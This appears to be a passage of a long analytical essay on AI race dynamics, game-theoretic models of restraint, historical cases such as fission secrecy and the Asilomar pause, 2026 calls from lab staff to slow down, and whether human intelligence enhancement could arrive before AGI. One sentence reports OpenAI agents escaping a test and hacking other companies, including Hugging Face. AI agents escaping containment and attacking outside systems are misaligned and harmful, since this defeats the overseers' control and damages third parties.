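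*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models two firms that can pause and restart whenever they like while safety research advances at its own pace. The firms race if the risk of getting ahead of safety research is low. If the risk is high, they can keep to a safe pace without a treaty, because neither wants to provoke the other into a race that could destroy both. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

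Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, which gives some support to the hope that enhanced alignment researchers would help slow the race. But even if safety research advanced almost as quickly as the firms could, they could still race if each expected the other to. Hidden progress also makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

When countries choose repeatedly, faster research also leaves less time for the benefits of cooperation to add up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between careful and accelerated development. In each round there is some chance that one of them reaches AGI, which ends the game. Until then, they earn whatever their existing AI brings in. Suppose that accelerating would gain a country 1 unit on average when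 AGI arrives, after allowing for the added danger, while careful development earns it 0.2 units more in every round before that. If each country has to keep to one policy, neither will want to accelerate alone as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 17%. If smarter researchers raised that chance from 10% to 20%, cooperation would break down, even though neither country had become more hostile or less aware of the risk.

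This effect works against the benefits of recognising the danger. In the same example, the countries could still cooperate at 20% if they also came to see the cost of a disaster as 0.2 units higher, because accelerating would then gain them only 0.8. Enhancement therefore helps only if people's understanding of the danger grows fast enough to make up for the shorter time left.

Governments could also limit speed directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities. The takeoff lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule limits their research spending. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, it doesn't slow the race at all, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster.

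Rivals might keep to a pact without outside enforcement if each side had something to offer. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager consider a deal in which the weaker state gives up one dangerous technology and the stronger state shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between the two states is within a certain range. Enhancement that changed the gap could make such a deal possible or undo one that was already working.

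## How gifted people who saw a danger have acted

Some gifted scientists have had to decide what to do about a danger they foresaw from their own work. Their intelligence had not been enhanced, but their choices are some evidence about whether very able people who see a danger hold back.

### Keeping fission secret

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that atoms might release energy in a chain reaction, in which each atom that broke apart set off others. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he tried to keep the idea out of the wrong hands. Szilard patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that people would think it too early to act "until it will be too late to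 take any action". Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting money. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

In January 1939 Szilard, then in New York, heard that scientists had split uranium atoms. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered his request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men understood the physics, and Szilard recalled that both wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for one. In March they found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction more plausible. Fermi believed that scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he accepted a majority decision and asked the journal to delay the papers.

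Szilard and his friends then drew up a scheme that would require little sacrifice from physicists. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the scheme, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it.

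That left Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had already published its own discovery of the neutrons. The group refused in early April. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American news release had also led them to think that American physicists were already publishing the same results.

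The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to one letter that an American journal had printed, but most of the reasons Weart found come down to distrust. As in the stag hunt, keeping quiet was worthwhile only if the others did too, so a clearer telegram might not have been enough to save the scheme.

The French also overestimated the competition, believing that laboratories everywhere were working on the question when only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. Fermi had reinforced this mistake in February when he wrote to Joliot-Curie that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was studying fission. In the race model where nobody knows any team's capability, a team that believes it has nine rivals may take as little as a fifth of the precautions it would take if it believed it had one.

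On 22 April French physicists published an estimate that each split atom released three to four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard tried again after war broke out. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded others to hold back theirs. In 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but kept it secret when a senior colleague asked. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on it. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Germany also put far less money and effort into a bomb than the United States did, so secrecy may not have changed the outcome.

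In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection to fission. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged for journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. The committee circulated sensitive papers privately and expected to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed this six months earlier.

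The physicists were as intelligent in 1940 as they had been in 1939, but their circumstances had changed. Germany was conquering France, and the new scheme to withhold papers needed only the cooperation of American scientists and a few editors. The editors would see any paper that broke the scheme before it was published.

### Building the bomb and objecting to its use

Leo Szilard was one of the first people to see the danger of an atomic bomb, but he sped up the race to build one. He wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and he feared a German victory more than he feared the bomb. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, warning that Germany might be working on such a weapon. According to Physics World, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Szilard became chief physicist at the project's Chicago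 laboratory and helped build the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts.

Work on the atomic bomb continued after the fear of a German bomb had ended, which suggests that fear wasn't the only motive. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project because of the German threat and left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. Rotblat later wrote that when he asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to see whether the theory would work. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. More intelligence wouldn't obviously have changed any of these motives, and it might have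 strengthened the curiosity.

In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck and including Szilard warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A scientific panel that included Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms and rejected them. It did not reach him before the attack on Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk.

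The Franck committee correctly predicted a nuclear arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. But by 1945 a government at war controlled the bomb and scientists could only advise it, whereas in 1939 a few laboratories could still have kept the crucial results secret.

### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists had more success. By the early 1970s they could make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, some of whom had developed the technique, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until they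 understood the hazards. As far as anyone knows, academic laboratories complied.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for those that seemed more dangerous. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American research, issued rules along these lines in 1976.

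The pause lasted only about seven months, and researchers expected to resume their work afterwards. Anyone who broke it would have struggled to publish the results and might have lost funding. There was also little money to be made yet. In 1976, Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique.

The experiments proved much less dangerous than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. James Watson, another signatory, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. The moratorium shows that able people can stop work they find exciting, but not that they can identify the right work to stop. It also did not restrain the Soviet Union, which secretly began using genetic engineering to develop biological weapons in the same years. Western scientists found out only much later.

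### Founders who feared AGI

Several people who feared AGI founded companies to build it. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Google bought the company in 2014.

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. The promise was meant to prevent a race, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful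 enough to deserve its help.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier wondered whether to work in AI at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he rejected the idea that AI carried a fixed chance of disaster and decided that the risk depended heavily on how people built and governed it. In the first part, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

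These founders were aware of the danger, as Benson-Tilsen hopes smarter people would be. But Altman and Amodei didn't trust others to build AI well, so they saw the danger as a reason to take part. They may also have had motives they didn't state, since the work was exciting and potentially very profitable.

### Whether a careful builder makes the race safer

Defenders of these companies argue that somebody will build AGI anyway, so it is better to have a careful builder in the lead than a careless one. Critics object that a careful builder is also another competitor and may make everyone hurry.

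Suppose the chance of disaster is p if an existing company wins and c if the careful newcomer wins. The newcomer has a chance w of winning, and its entry adds d to the chance of disaster whoever wins. The total risk changes from p to

p − w(p − c) + d

so entering makes the world safer only if w(p − c) is greater than d. If p is 40%, c is 20% and the newcomer has a one in five chance of winning, it lowers the risk by 4 percentage points before the effect of extra competition. If its entry makes everyone hurry enough to add 5 points, it does more harm than good. With an even chance of winning, it could add almost 10 points and still do good.

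A careful company therefore has to stay near the front to justify its existence, and staying there pressures its rivals. A successful race to the top would make d negative, because the company's example would make the others more careful. How much more careful the newcomer is also matters. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C, and both got a D+ for existential safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. These grades measure policies rather than the chance of disaster, but they don't suggest a large gap between p and c.

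Founders estimate c for themselves, and most will think well of their own judgement. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. In March 2023, Musk was among more than 1,000 people who signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI research (Fortune, 2023). Less than four months later, he announced xAI, a rival to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each new company may look justified to its founders even though together they make the race worse.

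### Calls for restraint in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

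More people inside the companies called for restraint in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories said that competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone, which is what one would expect from people in a prisoner's dilemma.

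Jacob Coxon sacrificed more than the signers, who gave up little. He had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned in September, two months before he would have received his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). In a statement reprinted in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, greater awareness of the danger changed the reason for racing without stopping it. eWeek reports that he did not think Anthropic was already cutting corners on safety, but feared that competition would eventually force it to.

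Two Anthropic employees who stayed backed much of what Coxon said. Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction above 10%, said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, as writing that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition for making every company spend too little on safety, and says he was joining METR to evaluate the companies from outside.

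In October Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, admits that he dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe his life's work was harmless. Their arguments didn't convince him, and he changed his mind only when he saw from ChatGPT how far the technology had come. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so his case shows that great ability doesn't prevent self-deception.

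Bengio accepts that employees have good reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack, and the risk that the companies become less careful if only careful people leave. But he thinks the companies' safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes comes second to making the next model easier to release. He rejects the argument that each company or country must reach AGI before a worse one does, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely. He compares the situation to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American offer to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

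Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen people described the internal debates to her. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

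Anthropic's reply is correct about the race. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would avoid some misuse by customers, but it could still use the model to build a better one. Its rivals would also know less about how far ahead it was.

Anthropic then unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised not to use each new frontier model for AI capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Amodei would accept a much longer wait if his rivals had to do the same, and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that superintelligence is six generations of models away once AI begins to improve itself.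 Six waits of 14 days would then delay it by 12 weeks at most, and probably less, because researchers could continue with the previous model. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by up to 12 to 18 months.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Who had to agree | Could others see a breach? | Money at stake | Feared enemy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, spring 1939 | Laboratories in four countries | Only after publication | Some, from nuclear power | Germany | Failed within weeks |
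| Fission, from June 1940 | American scientists and editors | Before publication | Little | Germany | Secrecy held |
| Bomb, 1944–45 | The US government | No | Little | Germany, then Japan | Bomb built and used |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists worldwide | Mostly | Little as yet | None the scientists knew of | Pause held for seven months |
| AI, 2026 | Several companies and at least two states | Partly | Trillions of dollars | China, for American companies | Many appeals, short delays |

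Whether others could see a breach seems to explain these results better than the number of groups does, since a handful of laboratories failed to agree in 1939 and a much larger number of biologists succeeded in 1974. Breit's committee saw papers before they were published, whereas a company can train a model in secret. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each AI company, like the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. They could make breaches visible, as the committee did for fission, if every serious competitor admitted them.

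Fear of Germany led American physicists to withhold their results, but also to build the bomb. Fear of China could similarly lead American companies to guard their discoveries more closely without slowing down. A treaty between enemies is harder to achieve than secrecy, because each side has to let the other check what it is doing.

The commercial stakes are far larger for AI than in the other cases. By July 2026, about a third of American wealth was in shares whose value depended on AI, according to Axios. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A leading company may sincerely want a slowdown and also benefit from one that preserves its lead. Rivals who suspect this have a reason to refuse, as the French did when a competing laboratory asked for secrecy.

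American antitrust law may also discourage agreements between AI companies, because regulators could treat joint limits on development as an attempt to restrict competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that this risk may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Amodei likewise thinks some of the coordination he proposes would need government support.

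Ability did help in one way, by making restraint less of a sacrifice. Szilard's group found a way to delay publication while protecting scientists' credit, and the biologists at Asilomar found precautions that let most experiments continue. Smarter people might find similar solutions for AI. But Szilard's plan failed in 1939 because one group didn't trust the others to follow it.

Five cases are too few to tell which of these conditions matters most, especially as several changed together. In 1940, for example, the war became more threatening and the scheme became easier to enforce.

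### Successful restraint is easy to miss

These cases may also make restraint look rarer than it is. When able people see a danger and quietly abandon the work, there is usually no disaster or famous invention to write about. Suppose scientists abandon ten of 20 dangerous projects and finish the other ten. If the public hears of every finished project but only one abandoned one, restraint will seem to have worked in one case out of 11, or about 9% of the time, instead of 50%.

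Some of Szilard's successes were nearly invisible too. The public knew about the bomb in 1945, but Weart had to piece together the story of the withheld papers from archives and interviews decades later. People interested in AI risk have since studied Szilard's case and looked for others. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Katja Grace's case study of whether he had reduced the danger, as people often claimed. AI Impacts has searched for other early responses to new risks and lists his secret patent as a relatively good match. But such searches can find only attempts that left a record.

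The same bias affects what we know about AI. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety resignations or mass statements from frontier laboratories since 2023. Nobody has counted the people who took the warnings seriously and never joined a laboratory. Those who did join are more likely to believe that building AGI is acceptable, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what all able people who see the danger would do. It is a better guide to the race, because the race can continue even if most such people stay out.

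## Whether enhanced people would arrive in time to matter

A child whose parents choose the best of ten embryos today will be born in 2027 and is unlikely to do original research before the 2040s. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years from birth, because the mathematician John von Neumann was making important contributions at about 20. One of his critics allows 20 to 25 years.

Biologists would first have to develop the methods that might add 30 to 50 points. One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought this could take five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion. Another made what they called a wild guess of about 50 years, reasoning that a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood safely before anyone tried larger changes.

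| Route | First births | Research begins, at ages 15 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten embryos | 2027 | 2042–2052 |
| Large gains, after five years' development | 2032 | 2047–2057 |
| Large gains, after ten years' development | 2037 | 2052–2062 |
| Large gains, after a trial generation | Not estimated | About 2076 |

These dates are for the first few enhanced people. Reaching the number needed to change a field would take longer, since many parents would hesitate and regulators would be cautious.

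### When forecasters expect AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. The dates below assume this happens. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the typical date for the first general AI is 20 years earlier.

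The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | |
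| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than most professionals | 2047 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than most professionals | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |

If Metaculus is right, a child born in 2027 will be three when AGI arrives. The expert panel leaves much more time. Combining its 80% with its median date gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, when the first people with large gains might be starting work.

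The panel's dates are probably too late. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it by less.

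AI development has also sped up since the panel answered. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, a figure reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

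Some AI forecasts changed quickly. In August the AI Futures Project said that its dates had hardly moved and that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the speed in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. By November it calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Its most bullish forecaster had previously given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of its forecasters now think it is likely to arrive in 2027.

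Supporters of enhancement largely accept the objection that enhanced people would arrive too late. *How to Make Superbabies* gives a more than 50% chance that AI takes over the world before the first highly enhanced generation grows up. Denecke and Korpan expect gene editing to matter strategically in perhaps 10 to 20% of possible futures, mainly those in which AGI proves hard to build or is delayed by a disaster or war, such as a war between the United States and China that keeps destroying chip factories. Benson-Tilsen says that enhancing future children would be almost totally useless if AGI came within 15 years.

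### Why supporters continue anyway

Benson-Tilsen doesn't think anyone should be very confident that AGI will come that soon. In March 2026 he argued that today's systems are skilled mainly where they have a lot of human work to copy. He sees little sign that they could have produced that work themselves, as humans did by thinking. They still need far more examples than people do to learn something, and he thinks they are much worse at forming new concepts. He also expected AI to do little for the most important research, because programming isn't what holds it back.

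The last point looks weaker since METR's assessment. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures, then programming was holding back much of that progress. Benson-Tilsen could answer that the current path doesn't lead to AGI. He may be right, but faster progress along that path will also show sooner whether he is.

His stronger reply doesn't depend on AGI being far away. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and enhancement would make the world safe in 50 years. Work that brought this forward to 40 years would help if AGI would otherwise have arrived in the decade between, which has a chance of

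0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 5.2%

If the chance of AGI arriving is 10% a year, the benefit is about 1%, which Benson-Tilsen still considers very valuable. At 16% a year, which matches the Metaculus median of about four years away, the benefit falls to 0.08%. But few people are certain of the rate. For someone who gives a four in five chance to 16% a year and a one in five chance to 2% a year, the expected benefit is about 1.7%. Almost all of this comes from the chance that AGI is slow to arrive, so a person can expect AGI by 2030 and still think enhancement is worth spending some money on.

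The calculation assumes that enhanced people would make the world safe, which is the point in dispute. Suppose instead that their arrival doubled the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 10%. If they arrived in year 40 rather than year 50, AGI by year 50 would be about 3.2 percentage points more likely. Timing affects the size of the benefit or harm, but we can't tell from it which to expect.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen would probably switch to this approach if someone funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that funding, he expects it to take decades, because nobody knows which change to an adult brain would make it much more intelligent. For each data point, researchers would have to try a change, wait months or years for the volunteer to develop new ways of thinking, and then measure the result with a test that practice couldn't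 distort. Animal tests could show whether a treatment was safe, but not whether it made people better at mathematics.

Research on embryos can use the genes and test scores of people already alive, and biologists can check most of the remaining steps in cells or animals. If that work takes ten years and the children need 20 more to grow up, a method for enhancing adults would have to be ready within 30 years to be faster. Adults have also lost many of the brain connections and much of the flexibility that children have, and the method might have to overcome that loss.

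### What a pause would be for

Benson-Tilsen considers a pause or ban on AGI research a top priority, but asks what people would do with the extra time. He compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which is wasted effort unless someone also repairs the hull, and enhancement would be a way to repair it. He hopes governments can ban large-scale training but doubts they can stop exploratory research, so the pause would become harder to enforce as theory advanced. He describes Yudkowsky's plan in similar terms, with other measures gaining an unstable delay and enhancement then offering a main way out.

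For this reply to work, today's politicians, executives and researchers would have to agree to a pause without help from enhanced people, and then maintain it until the children grew up. The table shows the chance that a pause would still be in force, for different yearly chances that it collapses.

| Yearly chance of collapse | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
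| 1% | 82% | 74% | 67% |
| 3% | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 13% |

Nobody knows which row of the table is realistic. The pause that biologists began in 1974 lasted seven months, though they never meant it to last decades. In this example, shortening the wait from 30 years to 20 would raise the chance of success by 8 to 14 percentage points, so a pause makes earlier work on enhancement more valuable.

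Once enhanced people grew up, they could strengthen the pause or break it. They would have less reason to break it than gifted people have to join AI companies today. Companies couldn't offer huge salaries for illegal training runs, and enhanced people would have been raised in a society that had already decided against AGI. But a few of them could still do exploratory research on ordinary computers.

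The earlier example of hidden training runs shows how much their choice could matter. In that example, inspectors lost track after about 13 years, before any enhanced child could have helped either side. Suppose a pause slows researchers, so that they take three years instead of two to halve the number of chips a dangerous run needs. Inspectors, who still take four years to halve the size of the smallest cluster they can find, would then keep up until year 40. The table shows what happens if enhanced people start work in year 25.

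| Whose pace enhanced people double | When inspectors lose track |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | Year 40 |
| Researchers' | Year 28 |
| Researchers' and inspectors' | Year 32 |
| Inspectors' | Never |

If enhanced people helped inspectors and AI researchers equally, the pause would still end eight years early. A government that wanted enhanced people to protect the pause would therefore need to attract them into inspection and keep most of them out of AI research, perhaps by matching the pay and prestige that AI companies offer now.

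Benson-Tilsen suggests that enhanced people might also help by developing a second generation of enhancement, finding a way to enforce a stronger ban, or reducing the material problems that tempt people to take risks with AGI. Most of these would take further decades, so the pause would have to last well beyond when the first enhanced people started work.

### Effects before anyone grows up

Enhancement could affect the race as soon as people expected it to work. *HIA and X-risk part 2* considers that companies might hurry to build AGI before enhanced people can replace or stop them. It also considers that a government might speed up AI research to avoid falling behind a rival that was enhancing its citizens and not sharing the method.

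This is unlikely to matter much to companies at present. A laboratory that expects to build AGI by 2030 has no reason to fear people who will start work in 2047, and its existing competitors are a much more urgent reason to hurry. The motive would be stronger if AGI turned out to be decades away, or during a pause, which companies might lobby to end before a generation of highly intelligent inspectors grew up.

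The argument about states is more plausible, because governments plan further ahead and worry about relative power. A country that started enhancing children ten years late would stay ten years behind for a generation, whereas it might catch up in AI by buying chips. But governments may pursue AGI even without this reason. Forecasters on Metaculus already expect a national project to build AGI, on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes, to begin around February 2028.

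States might also race each other over enhancement. A critic of Benson-Tilsen's proposal worried that dictatorships would impose useful traits on their citizens, and that democracies would feel forced to do the same. Benson-Tilsen answered that dictatorships could already force people to use IVF and embryo screening, but as far as he knows they don't. He thinks controlling reproduction would require mass violence, though he accepts that the temptation will grow as the methods improve. He would like international rules against forcing people to have children or choosing citizens' personalities. A race over enhancement wouldn't necessarily speed up AI, but it could make rival states more hostile to each other, and in the race model hostility leads to fewer precautions.

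These are only arguments so far, and Benson-Tilsen gives no example of a company or government that has sped up AI research because of enhancement. Fear of a rival's progress can start a crash programme, as the fission case shows. Szilard pressed for an American bomb because he feared a German one. But he ​feared a bomb within a few years, and a rival's enhanced children would leave much more time to respond.

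There is better evidence that enhancement causes conflict. He Jiankui drew widespread condemnation for creating the first gene-edited children. *How to Make Superbabies* reports that American law stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit embryos, while more than a dozen countries have no law against embryo editing and five others allow exceptions. Its authors were trying to persuade a laboratory to start a company outside the United States. Most of their readers knew about AI risk, but the discussion among them still soon turned to the Holocaust and forced sterilisation.

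It is less clear whether such quarrels would distract governments from AGI, as Benson-Tilsen fears. This hasn't been tested, because enhancement is still too small a field. A serious dispute would become more likely once one country had visibly enhanced children, but by then the important agreements on AI might already have succeeded or failed.

The prospect that human geniuses would bring abundance could also slow AI research before any of them grew up. Benson-Tilsen supposes that this effect is "not very large", because many developers want money, power or status and would find another justification for their work.

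### Who would get access

Benson-Tilsen defends enhancement on the assumption that anyone could use it, partly because this is the harder case to defend. He doesn't think inventors would have to share a method with everyone immediately. But he expects that keeping it for a chosen few would usually fail because it would cause so much justified conflict.

With open access, enhanced people would spread across society. The effect on the race would depend on how many of them chose capabilities research, and on how much more enhancement helped that work than it helped alignment or regulation. Society's rewards would influence that choice more than the inventors' intentions. Open access would also leave the majority better able to restrain any group that broke the rules.

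Enhancing only safety researchers seems the surest way to favour alignment, but it would require a method that works on adults. Nobody can tell which embryo will become a safety researcher, and a safety researcher's child may choose to work for an AI company or in an unrelated field.

A small group might also lack other qualities that the work requires. Benson-Tilsen thinks wisdom, persistence and philosophical insight will be even harder to increase than IQ, so society may have to enhance many people and hope that some have these qualities by chance. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the right combination. A selected group of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including such a person. Open access for a million people would produce about 1,000 of them, but AI companies could recruit from the other 999,000. If a method for enhancing adults ever works, restricted access becomes more attractive,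 because choosing adults who have already shown these qualities would improve the small group's chances.

Such a method would be difficult to keep secret, as Muehlhauser thought in 2013, and close to impossible if it involved embryos. The techniques for raising intelligence are almost the same as those for preventing disease but target different genes, so any clinic that offered disease prevention could learn to offer intelligence enhancement. Thousands of scientists in genetics, stem cell biology and reproductive medicine publish the necessary research for their own reasons. Companies already sell embryo screening to reduce the risk of disease, which gives the public a legitimate interest in fair access.

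One country might still keep an advantage for some years. IVF needs skilled staff, and genetic scores work best for the population that supplied the data, so a country with different ancestry groups would have to collect its own data. In the original race model, this advantage would make the race safer if the country already led in AI and more dangerous if it was behind. But the model leaves out the 20 years in which the other side would know the change was coming. A hostile country that was only moderately behind in AI might use that time to gamble on an unsafe system.

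Benson-Tilsen would prefer a strongly liberal democracy to develop the technology first, so that the country could work out a good way to live with it before others copied it. He doesn't propose a permanent monopoly. A critic suggested offering free enhancement to people who also agreed to have their moral character improved, but nobody knows how to do that.

The first users will probably be rich. *How to Make Superbabies* reports, from a co-author's time working at Genomic Prediction, that a surprising number of the company's customers were billionaires. Early access would then depend on money rather than on concern about AI, and the first enhanced people would have no special reason to favour safety.

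### Who is paying for it

In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, announced a funding round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" in which it planned to give $2 million to $4 million. Developing a powerful method within ten years might cost at least $200 million, and $4 million is only 2% of that.

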